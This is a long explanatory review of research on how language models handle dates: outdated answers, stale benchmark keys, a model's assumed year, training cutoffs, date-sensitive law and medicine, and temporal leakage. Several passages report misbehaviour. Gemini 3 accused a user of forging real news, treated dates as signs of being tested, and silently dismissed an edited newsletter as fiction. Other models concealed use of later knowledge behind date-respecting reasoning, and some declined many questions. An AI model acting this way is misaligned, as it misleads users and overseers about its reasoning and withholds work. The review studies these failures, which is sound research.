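When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2-7B named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the model's September 2022 cutoff. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named someone who doesn't appear in the club's record. The researchers count answers like the second as invented, although a real coach could be missing from the record.

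A model's confidence is an unreliable way to find outdated answers. About 31 percent of outdated answers like Tuchel came with less uncertainty about the next token than the typical correct answer. The researchers had more success with a linear probe, which they trained on the model's activations at the first token of the answer to separate outdated names from invented ones. Given one answer of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 89 to 99 percent of the time across the six models, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

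Another probe predicted whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, and ranked pairs correctly 80 to 93 percent of the time. The model can't have read about later events, but it may have learned how often a post changes hands or when a term is due to end.

Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with a simple formula based on past turnover. If a post changes hands ρ times a year, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is

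1 − e^(−ρ*t*).

For a coaching job that changes hands every two years, this gives 78 percent after three years, compared with 31 percent for an office that changes hands every eight years. On the same questions, the formula ranked pairs correctly 71 percent of the time and the probe 90.5 percent, so the activations contain information beyond the rate of past changes. The probe worked less well for facts that Dolma, a large public training corpus, rarely mentions with a date.

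Hossain and colleagues also trained a probe to detect conflicts between two stored names, but it performed close to chance. On this evidence, it is easier to detect that a model's answer has probably expired than that the model already knows a newer one. Detecting a probably expired answer is enough to decide when to search. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20 percent of the questions, choosing them with Elbadry and colleagues' probe caught 63 percent of outdated answers, compared with 49 percent for the turnover formula and 45 percent for uncertainty about the first token. Using the probe, like redirecting attention, requires access to the model's internals.

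### Tests with outdated answer keys

Benchmarks can hide these errors if their answers are old. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses a point. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys of five popular benchmarks with search results from July 2025. The percentages in the table cover only questions whose answers can change.

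| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answer in the key | GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and lost the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37 | 20 |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64 | 17 |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24 | 24 |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37 | 23 |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28 | 22 |

The other seven models lost points this way on 8 to 22 percent of the questions. Such a test would score a model too high if it gives outdated answers and too low if it has newer knowledge.

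The exact figures are doubtful. Reviewers found about a tenth of the sampled search answers inaccurate. The 64 percent for BoolQ is surprising because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would match the key about half the time. For Natural Questions, the figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to almost every question with an outdated key. The same model extracted the supposedly current answers from the search results, which may have made its own answers match them more often.

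BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and these passages have aged too. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key. With them, it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with the current facts. The old text apparently made the model more likely to give old answers.

Newer benchmarks build time into the questions. Nakshatri and colleagues' test has a separate answer key for each training cutoff. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether models detect that a text doesn't match the date of a question, and whether they refuse questions with impossible dates. GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 15 models, 79.36, but all of them had trouble with texts from the wrong period.

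## What year the model takes it to be

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new model Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, but the model disputed this. He showed it articles and pictures from that year. According to his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model accused him of making them with generative AI and cited details in search thumbnails as evidence. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and agreed that he was right.

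Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) dates the test to the day before the model's release on 18 November. Karpathy suspected he had an early version with a stale *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before the user's messages. If the prompt gave an old date, the developer had misinformed the model. His account doesn't establish whether it did, so it is weak evidence about the version Google released.

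Google's developer page *Gemini models* gives January 2025 as the cutoff, so the model's weights contained almost nothing about the events in Karpathy's articles. The articles alone offered no easy way to tell real news from a forgery. But a later date should not have been surprising, because people always use a model after its training data end.

A model with no other information about the date should guess one somewhat later than its cutoff, because it is used after that point. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives June 2026 as the model's cutoff, 1 September 2026 as its release date and 1 September 2027 as the earliest date the company may retire it. Over that year of use, the true date will be about eight months past the cutoff on average, and two thirds of the period will fall in 2027.

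### Real news treated as fiction

Users have also described cases in which Gemini 3 was given the right date but expressed doubt about it in its reasoning. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports asking the model to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning described that date as being in the future, her newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an invented model. The model then returned its edits without mentioning any of this.

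Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described the search results as alternate reality or satire. On another question, the stated date, 12 February 2026, had the opposite of its intended effect, because the model took it as further evidence that someone was testing it.

These are observations by individual users, who are more likely to post strange replies than ordinary ones, and nobody counted how often this happens. According to the February post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main problem was wasted computation. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a worse result, in which the model offered to add references to a website and supplied links that didn't work.

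Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many tests that it now treats everything as a test. A commenter on the February post suggests that training to resist manipulation by planted text made the model too suspicious. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The reports concern Gemini 3 or don't state the version, so they don't establish whether later Gemini models behave differently.

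### Two measures of a model's year

Besides asking a model for the year, researchers can infer what year it assumes from the verb tense it uses. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford had models continue the words "In 1960 there" and repeated this with other years. A model should continue with "was" or "were" if it treats the year as past, and prefer "is", "are" or "will" if it treats the year as the present or future.

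The *associative year* is the first year *y* for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will),

where each probability is for the word that follows "In *y* there". The researchers put present and future forms together because English often uses the present for future events, as in "In 2030 there is an election". The *declarative year* is what the model states when asked. It is the average answer to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

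Across 13 base models, the associative year differed from the published cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which measures how well a model predicts successive versions of Wikipedia pages, was off by an average of 2.71 years.

All the cutoffs were in 2020 or 2023, so always guessing 2023 would have given an average error of only 1.15 years. More convincingly, the method separated the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for all five models with a 2020 cutoff and 2021 to 2024 for the other eight.

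Adding a month to the prompt lowered the average error to nine months. More than half of the total error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose tenses changed at January 2029 although its data ended in December 2023. The average error for the other 12 models was under five months.

### Where the two years come from

OLMo 2 helps trace where both years come from because its developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They trained it on general web text, then on a smaller selection of better text, and finally on example instructions with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The table tracks the 1-billion-parameter version through training. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the ten prompts, and the last column is the average probability the model assigned to the year it stated.

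| After training on | Associative year | Declarative year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 2021 | 2015 ± 2.3 | 4% |
| Selected text | 2023 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6% |
| Instructions and answers | about 2023 | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60% |

The model therefore has an associative year before it learns to follow instructions. That year seems to reflect how the training text uses tenses. The researchers counted how often the exact words "In [year] there" preceded each verb. The counts gave 2020 for the web text and 2024 for the selected text, close to the model's 2021 and 2023.

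The year a model states becomes consistent only with fine-tuning, and the researchers tested what in the fine-tuning data was responsible. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a single year whenever it answered, but that year was 2021. When they instead kept all the examples and added 200 to every number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions made the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

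The two years also differ inside the model. For the associative year, the researchers found a single direction in the activations of OLMo2-7B that controls the tense, at the last token of the written year in layers 4 to 22. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another usually changed the verb's tense to match the first year. With a random direction, the model gave the expected tense in only 14 percent of cases, which were those where the tense didn't need to change. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact, with the year as the subject and its tense as the stored attribute.

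They found no comparable place for the declarative year. They disabled parts of the model while it completed four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered varied with the wording, and the first word was often the most influential even when it had nothing to do with time. The model may still use a shared mechanism that this method missed, since disabling components is a crude test and the measurements covered only the first three digits of the year.

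### Moving one year without the other

To keep a model current, a developer could state the year in the system prompt, fine-tune the model on examples with later years, or edit the weights. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried all three on OLMo2-1B. To test the system prompt, they used a version that had seen "The current year is 2023" during fine-tuning, then replaced 2023 with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250.

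The model stated the target year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7 percent. A version fine-tuned on examples without such a system prompt stated the target year in 50.7 percent of cases, so part of the success came from practice with this kind of instruction.

The table shows where both years ended up for two of the targets. The researchers made a separate edit to the weights for each year.

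| Method | Declarative, target 2005 | Associative, target 2005 | Declarative, target 2041 | Associative, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 2005 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Edit aimed at the declarative year | 2005 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the associative year | 2023 | 1999 | 2023 | 2041 |

Each edit changed the year it targeted and barely changed the other. The paper does not report applying both edits to the same model, which would be an obvious next step.

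The 1.7 percent match rate depends heavily on the choice of target years. Most of the 351 targets are decades or centuries away, while a developer needs only the next few years. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all of the roughly six matches must be among those 12 targets. It therefore matched the prompt for about half of them, though some matches may be luck because it was already close to those years.

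Fine-tuning was also better at moving the year forward, the useful direction, than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports one success in eight because only exact matches count. For targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, the associative year moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050. It stayed near 2020 when the target was 2223 or any year in the past.

But a model's choice of tense can be confused on either side of the year at which it first changes, so the researchers also compared the model's tenses for every year from 1900 to 2250 with the ideal pattern. On this measure, the models fine-tuned for 2041 and 2058 did worse than a model that gave the two groups of verbs equal odds for every year. Fine-tuning had moved the year at which the tense first changed, but the models still didn't separate past from future sensibly.

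Other models varied widely. The table shows how often a year in the system prompt produced an exact match, in percent.

| Model | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100 | 16 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 31 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 53 |

A prompt can change the associative year, and in Qwen3.5-27B it set the year exactly for more than half of the targets. Results did not improve steadily with model size, and the researchers tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters, so the findings can't be extended to the models behind the main assistants.

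### Whether the assumed year affects facts

The paper doesn't test whether changing either year changes a model's answers to factual questions. A model might write "In 2025 there will be" in 2026 and still name the right president. The paper also doesn't show that the associative year caused Gemini's behavior. The researchers cite Karpathy's experience as a reason for studying the problem, but they didn't test Gemini.

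Two side experiments suggest that the associative year is tied to written years rather than to a general sense of when things happened. In one, OLMo 2 models continued phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The games were in 2026, after the models' cutoff, but the models preferred the past tense for them as strongly as for events of 2010.

The other is the previous section's test of recurring facts, such as the latest Olympic host. The base models' answers implied widely scattered years well before the cutoff, even though the same models' choice of tense pointed to 2023 or 2024. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54 percent of the questions, and their other answers implied years closer to the cutoff.

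A model can therefore have a fairly accurate associative year and still give outdated answers. Correcting the year probably wouldn't help much, since adding a current date barely changed accuracy in the tests by Nakshatri and colleagues.

### Published and measured cutoffs

A published cutoff is usually the date when the training data end, but a model knows less about the period just before that date. People write about an event for years, and a model whose data end in June has seen only a few weeks of text about events in May. New collections of web pages also contain many old pages. Cheng and colleagues, who devised the older method based on Wikipedia pages, found that these old pages are one reason models' knowledge often ends earlier than their developers state.

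In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates after which the average score dropped abruptly.

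| Model | Developer's cutoff | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 | December 2024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | February 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | none |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for the period before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text.

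The scores don't establish this. The model declined 29 percent of the questions about the earliest period and 47 percent of those about the middle one. If declined questions scored zero, the model was about as accurate in both periods when it did answer, with an average score of about 1.75. It may have declined more questions about the middle period because it knew less, or because its training made it more cautious about recent events.

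There is also reason to doubt that the February 2023 drop marks a boundary between training stages. Kimi K2 and two versions of Mistral Medium dropped within a week of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-27B. These five models come from four developers, who are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used some of the same data. The later drops are better evidence, since their dates differ between models and mostly fall close to the published cutoffs.

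The cutoff dates that models gave for themselves were much less accurate. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021. A model can't inspect its training data, so its answer has to come from text about cutoffs in that data. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff of the first ChatGPT, and many web pages repeat that date, so GPT-OSS-120B may have learned it from them.

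Some developers now publish more than one cutoff date for a model. Anthropic gives the date when a model's training data end and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says its data run to July 2025. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

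OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a single knowledge cutoff, 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may end in January 2025 in some domains. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* includes the same warning, while *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gives only March 2026.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's two cutoff dates are 14 months apart, and Google DeepMind doesn't list which domains each one covers. Leo XIV was elected between them, so a user can't tell from the published cutoff whether the model learned in training who the current pope is, even if it correctly answers questions about software from early 2026.

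### What a date in the prompt can do

Whether a model receives today's date depends on the software around it. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (2025) found that Gemini's web app had the current time, but developers who connected their own programs to the model had to supply it. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the same model gave the right date in the app and a date in May 2024 in Google's tool for developers.

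Adding the date takes little effort and is worth doing. With it, a model can state the year, work out whether a dated event is in the past, and judge how much it may have missed since its cutoff. It can also write better search queries. A model that assumes it is 2024 may search for "best phones 2024" and retrieve old pages. Google's advice for Gemini 3 Flash, as reproduced by Tabbit, is to tell the model to follow the supplied date when it writes queries, with the application filling in the year each time.

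The software has to keep the date current. A year typed once into the instructions becomes wrong in January, and a conversation that lasts several days needs the date updated. Even when given the correct date, a model can still make mistakes in calculations with it. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a developer reports that Gemini models got many weekdays wrong when given a list of dates, so it makes sense to include the day of the week with the date.

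Telling a model the date doesn't give it facts that its weights don't contain. In *Gemini lives in 2024*, Spaceaveiro set the correct date in a program that used Gemini but still couldn't get recent news. The reply recommended turning on Google Search. Search doesn't always solve the problem either. Android Authority (2025) reported that in May 2025, the AI summaries in Google's own search engine gave wrong answers to the question "Is it 2025?" Google corrected this within about two days.

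Stating the current date also cannot make a model treat recent events as real, as the users' reports about Gemini 3 illustrate. Adding the training cutoff might help, because it explains why the news looks unfamiliar. But in experiments by Wallat and colleagues, stating both dates and asking about change made some models accept both true and false updates more often.

A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes teaching models during training that they will be months out of date and that search results will often be surprising. This addresses the users' complaint more directly than supplying the date, which Gemini already had. It could also make a model more likely to accept invented news, so anyone who tries it would need to test it on false reports as well as true ones.

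## Questions about an earlier date

A date in a prompt can also call for older information. "As of 2013" elicited the newer of two stored officeholders, but the date in a legal question often calls for the older rule. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events took place, so someone who asks in 2026 about a contract from 2016 may need a rule that lawmakers have since repealed.

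### A blood sample in March 2017

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 312 questions about German statutes. In one question, set on 3 March 2017, police stop a motorist who smells of alcohol and slurs his speech. An officer immediately orders a doctor to take a blood sample. A judge is on duty and could approve the order, but the officer deliberately doesn't ask, because he thinks he can decide such cases himself. The model must say whether his order was lawful.

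In March 2017, Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure left decisions about blood samples to a judge. The police could act alone only if waiting for a judge would endanger the investigation. A judge was available, so that exception didn't apply, and there was no separate exception for traffic offenses. The order was therefore unlawful.

On 24 August 2017, a new version came into force that lets the police order blood samples themselves for certain traffic offenses, including drunk driving. If the officer had stopped the same motorist that September, his order would have been lawful. A model that applied today's text to the March case would reach the wrong answer through reasoning that looks sound. The question doesn't mention an amendment, so the date is the only hint that an older version might apply.

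Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from old and new versions of six statutes. Two senior law students and a lawyer then accepted 312 of the 697 questions. They missed at least one error. The blood-sample question says 3 March 2017 was a Tuesday, but it was a Friday. Of the accepted questions, 113 depend on an older version of one provision, and 84 combine several provisions, including at least one in an older version. One of these asks whether a company can recover €1.2 million from an auditor for a careless audit in March 2020. At the time, the law capped such claims at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million.

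The other 115 questions test for the opposite error, applying a rule that is too old. Their answers depend on versions of the law that came into force after 1 November 2024, later than the training data of the models tested on these questions. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025.

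### Memory, web search and supplied statutes

The models answered from memory, with web search, or with statutes that a program supplied. In the last condition, the program read the date in the question and excluded every version of a statute not in force on that date. It then found provisions either by similarity or by letting the model choose from a table of contents. The two methods gave similar results, and the table shows those from the second.

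Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of answers with a fully correct outcome, and the second is the percentage that fully applied the right version of the law.

| Model | Version needed | Memory | Web search | Supplied statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newest | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newest | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 83 / 71 |
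| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 81 / 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 44 / 47 |

When answering from memory, the models seldom applied the right version of the law, whether the case called for the older or the newer one. Prior and colleagues don't count how many of the failures on older cases came from applying a rule that was too new. Some answers may have used a still older version or the wrong provision, and others were refusals. Even prompts that included no legal texts contained the instruction to rely only on the texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions about a single older provision.

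The outcomes also don't fit a model that applies the wrong version every time. Such a model would get nearly every outcome wrong, because the reviewers rejected questions where both versions led to the same result. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40 percent right from memory, although none of its reasoning earned full marks. The researchers attribute the correct outcomes to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions.

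With web search, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Scores did not differ significantly in the other conditions. The researchers suspect that search engines favor recent pages, though old law may also be harder to find online. They describe their evidence of a preference for recent law as mixed.

Restricting a search to older pages doesn't reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes an audit of Google's "before:" filter on 393 forecasting questions. Later information was widespread in the results, sometimes because someone had updated a page after its listed date.

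### Habit or missing ability

A model that applies today's rule to a case from 2017 may habitually choose the newest version, or it may be unable to find the version that applied because it never learned the old text or can't work out which events matter. A reminder to consider the date could correct the habit but wouldn't give the model a text it never learned. The German results don't distinguish between these explanations, because supplying the right version, which helped most models a great deal, should help in either case.

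Separating them requires counting errors in each direction, checking that the model knows both versions, and testing a reminder that adds no information. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did all three with Chinese court cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governs many disputes that reach court later, such as one about a guarantee from 2016. The researchers collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the older statutes, and tested models on random samples of them.

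The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims without the court's reasoning, and had to name the applicable provisions and their versions. Each model's score is the number of provisions it got right, including the version, divided by the total number that either it or the court selected. A model that names both provisions the court applied but gets one version wrong scores 0.5.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors applied the Civil Code where older law governed. At most 14 percent applied older law where the Civil Code governed.

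Most of the models knew both versions well enough to tell them apart. When shown a provision and two statutes, they identified which statute it came from 88 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also correctly answered more than 80 percent of 16 questions about when the new code covers earlier events. Ignorance is therefore probably not the main cause of their errors, though the models may still have gaps in knowledge, because recognizing an old provision is easier than recalling it.

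The reminder told models to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively, but it didn't explain the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on older cases rose from at most 0.15 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort. Both models could clearly do better than they did by default, which is good evidence of a habit. But they still scored half or less of the maximum, so the habit wasn't their only problem. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from about 0.02 to about 0.11.

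Without a reminder, more reasoning often didn't help. The version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly scored 0.29, while the version that reasons first scored 0.02, possibly because it reasoned carefully about the wrong code. A longer reminder, which also explained the rule and its exceptions, raised the reasoning version's score to 0.45.

Huang and colleagues also measured how uncertain four open models were about the next token wherever their reasoning mentioned statutes or their dates. Uncertainty rose with the reminders, and the researchers suggest that the models were reconsidering a choice they had taken for granted. But a reminder changes what a model writes about, so the measurements before and after it come from different passages.

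Favoring the new code can be reasonable. The two halves are equal by design, and the same habit would cause fewer errors in an area where most disputes arose after 2021. Chinese courts also sometimes apply the Civil Code to earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law, so a model that went strictly by date would make mistakes.

### Letting software choose the version

France's standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018 and fell in steps to 25 percent in 2022. All these rates appeared in article 219 of the tax code, so the article number doesn't identify the version. A similarity search can't easily distinguish the versions either, as with the company deadline that changed from 30 days to 60.

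Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked 11 models 209 questions about past values in this code. The models answered 3.0 percent correctly from memory, 2.7 percent when given the current text of the article, and 98.3 percent when software retrieved the version for the date in the question.

The test's design largely explains the two low figures. The researchers had removed any question that a model answered from memory in four attempts, and the current text lacked the right value for 208 of the 209 questions. The high figure shows that models read the right version accurately once software has chosen it, but not whether they could choose it themselves. Cymbler and colleagues also write that a leading model would give 25 percent as the rate for 2018, yet they excluded well-known rates like this one from the test because leading models reliably get them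 right.

Software that selects legal rules by date needs the dates each rule applies to, which can differ from the dates it was in force. As *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) explains, a tax law can be in force in October but cover only events from the following January, and a more lenient criminal law can cover acts committed before it existed. *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, therefore has separate tests for whether a model can name the version in force on a date and whether it can relate that version to a case.

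### Superseded medical guidelines

Doctors and researchers who review old cases need to know what guidelines recommended at the time. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from guidelines that had changed. The options for each were the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". They asked every question twice, changing only the year of the guideline.

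In one example, a Korean woman has a body mass index of 24.2, a waist of 87 centimeters, diabetes and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, because her index is below 25. Under the society's 2024 guideline, her waist measurement helps confirm excess fat, and she has clinical obesity.

GPT-5 got 79.7 percent right for the newer guidelines and 37.7 percent for the older ones. GPT-4.1 got 78.1 and 27.4 percent. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's score on the older guidelines to 51.9 percent, but neither of the two sets tested raised GPT-4.1's score on them by more than 3.6 points. In one failure, the search found the right guideline along with other documents, and the researchers suspect the other documents interfered.

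The gap may arise because the questions favor the newer answer, even though it looks like a habit of choosing the newest guideline. A language model wrote each patient's case to test the newer guideline, and the question about the older guideline reused that case with only the year changed. In one published example, about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the newer recommendation is also the longest and most thorough option. A model that picked whichever option sounded most careful would show the same gap.

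Another test checked whether models agreed with the old and the new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time for 3.6 percent of the guidelines, apparently 2 out of 55. It always favored the newer recommendation for 12.7 percent, and its answers followed no regular pattern for 78.2 percent. A fixed preference for the newest guideline therefore explains only a small part of its behavior on this test.

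This test is very strict, though. Each guideline requires 54 answers, and a model that got each one right 98 percent of the time would get all 54 right only about a third of the time. The expected pattern also requires the model to agree with the older recommendation in every year before the update, including years before anyone had published it, so a well-informed model could fail for disagreeing. Guan and colleagues have good evidence that models handle superseded guidelines poorly, but less evidence about why.

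### Leaving out later knowledge

Someone who tests an investment strategy on data from 2021 needs a model that doesn't use what happened in 2022. Unlike finding an old rule, this requires the model to leave out facts it knows. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to do this, a failure they call temporal leakage.

Their benchmark has four tasks. Each cell below gives the percentage of leaks with a basic prompt, then the percentage when the prompt also told the model not to use later information.

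| Task (number of prompts) | What counts as a leak | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price one year ahead (1,757) | Within 3% of the real price | 87 / 7 | 87 / 44 | 36 / 6 |
| Date an event 7 days ahead (304) | The exact date | 67 / 38 | 60 / 27 | 97 / 98 |
| Date the same event a year ahead | The exact date | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 | 86 / 72 |
| List facts about a topic (630) | A fact found only in the later Wikipedia page | 13 / 10 | 20 / 21 | 14 / 14 |
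| List notable research papers (98) | Any paper from after the date | 82 / 86 | 66 / 81 | 78 / 77 |

For share prices and events, the researchers counted only answers that the model knew when they asked without a date restriction. Otherwise, a model could pass just because it didn't know the answer.

One prompt tells the model to assume it is 11 January 2012 and asks for the exact date when the cruise ship Costa Concordia "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". GPT-4o answered 13 January 2012. That counts as a leak, but the question describes the shipwreck as a past event, so the model has to choose between the stated date and the question's premise. When the two differ by only a few days, it could easily treat the stated date as a mistake. This may partly explain why leaks are more common with shorter gaps.

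The basic prompt for Wikipedia facts, as printed, gives no date. Adding one made almost no difference, so those rates may mostly reflect how often models mention recent facts whether or not the prompt gives a date.

With the explicit instruction, GPT-4o's share-price forecasts rarely matched the real price, but their average distance from analysts' forecasts grew from $72 to $491. Stock splits may explain part of this increase. Amazon and Alphabet each split one share into 20 in 2022, so a forecast based only on information from 2021 could be thousands of dollars too high.

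ExAnte shows that models often use later information even when the prompt sets a past date. It doesn't show that they habitually choose the newest item, because a shipwreck has no older date they could have given instead.

Newer models do better on the event questions, at least when the gap isn't very short. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when the event was 30 days ahead, GPT-5.4 leaked in 7 percent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 41 percent. Older models from the same companies had leaked in 34, 35 and 97 percent of cases with basic prompts, though the prompts differ somewhat between the studies. With a gap of one day, the newer models still leaked in 44 to 50 percent of cases.

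The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and the instruction worked better before the question than after it.

Ding and colleagues also trained small models to judge whether a given answer used information from after a stated date, and to explain why. For Qwen2.5-7B, the leak rate on the event questions fell from 76.8 to 0.8 percent. But every event in the test comes after the stated date, so a model that learned to decline all such questions would score just as well. The Wikipedia task is a better check because the model has to produce facts. On that task, the leak rate fell from 21.8 to 14.0 percent, and the share of facts supported by the older page rose from 61.7 to 66.2 percent.

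Even an answer without an obvious leak may depend on later knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models told to ignore what they had learned after a certain date still had an advantage on forecasting questions about events in their training data. They kept this advantage even when their written reasoning appeared to respect the date. The paper recommends testing forecasts only on events after a model's training cutoff.

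## Assistants that named a dead pope

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the text that a model read. In a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, software decides whether to search the web and which pages to put in the prompt. An assistant of this kind can name a dead pope for at least three reasons:

- It made no search and answered from parametric memory.
- It searched but retrieved an old page.
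- It retrieved a current page, but the model rejected the news as false or failed to apply it.

Assistants don't search for every question, because searching is expensive and slow. An automated step, often called routing, decides whether to search based on signals in the prompt and its context. The companies don't disclose how routing works, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

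A user sees only the answer, but it can contain clues to why it is wrong. Links suggest that the assistant searched, and opening them shows what it could have read. A lack of links suggests, but doesn't prove, that it didn't search. If the answer becomes right as soon as the user asks for a search, the assistant probably hadn't searched before.

### The broadcasters' study

The best-known evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real search queries and included "Who is the Pope?" Journalists at the broadcasters then rated 2,709 of the answers without knowing which assistant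 had produced each one.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The table gives this percentage for each assistant. The last column is calculated from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out misquotations.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Missing context | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 23 | 18 |
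| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 13 | 14 |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem but the fewest with a significant factual error. Most of its problems were with sourcing, and 42 percent of its answers had no link to a specific page. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem would be about 34 percent instead of 45. Across all four assistants, 20 percent of answers had significant accuracy problems, counting misquotations.

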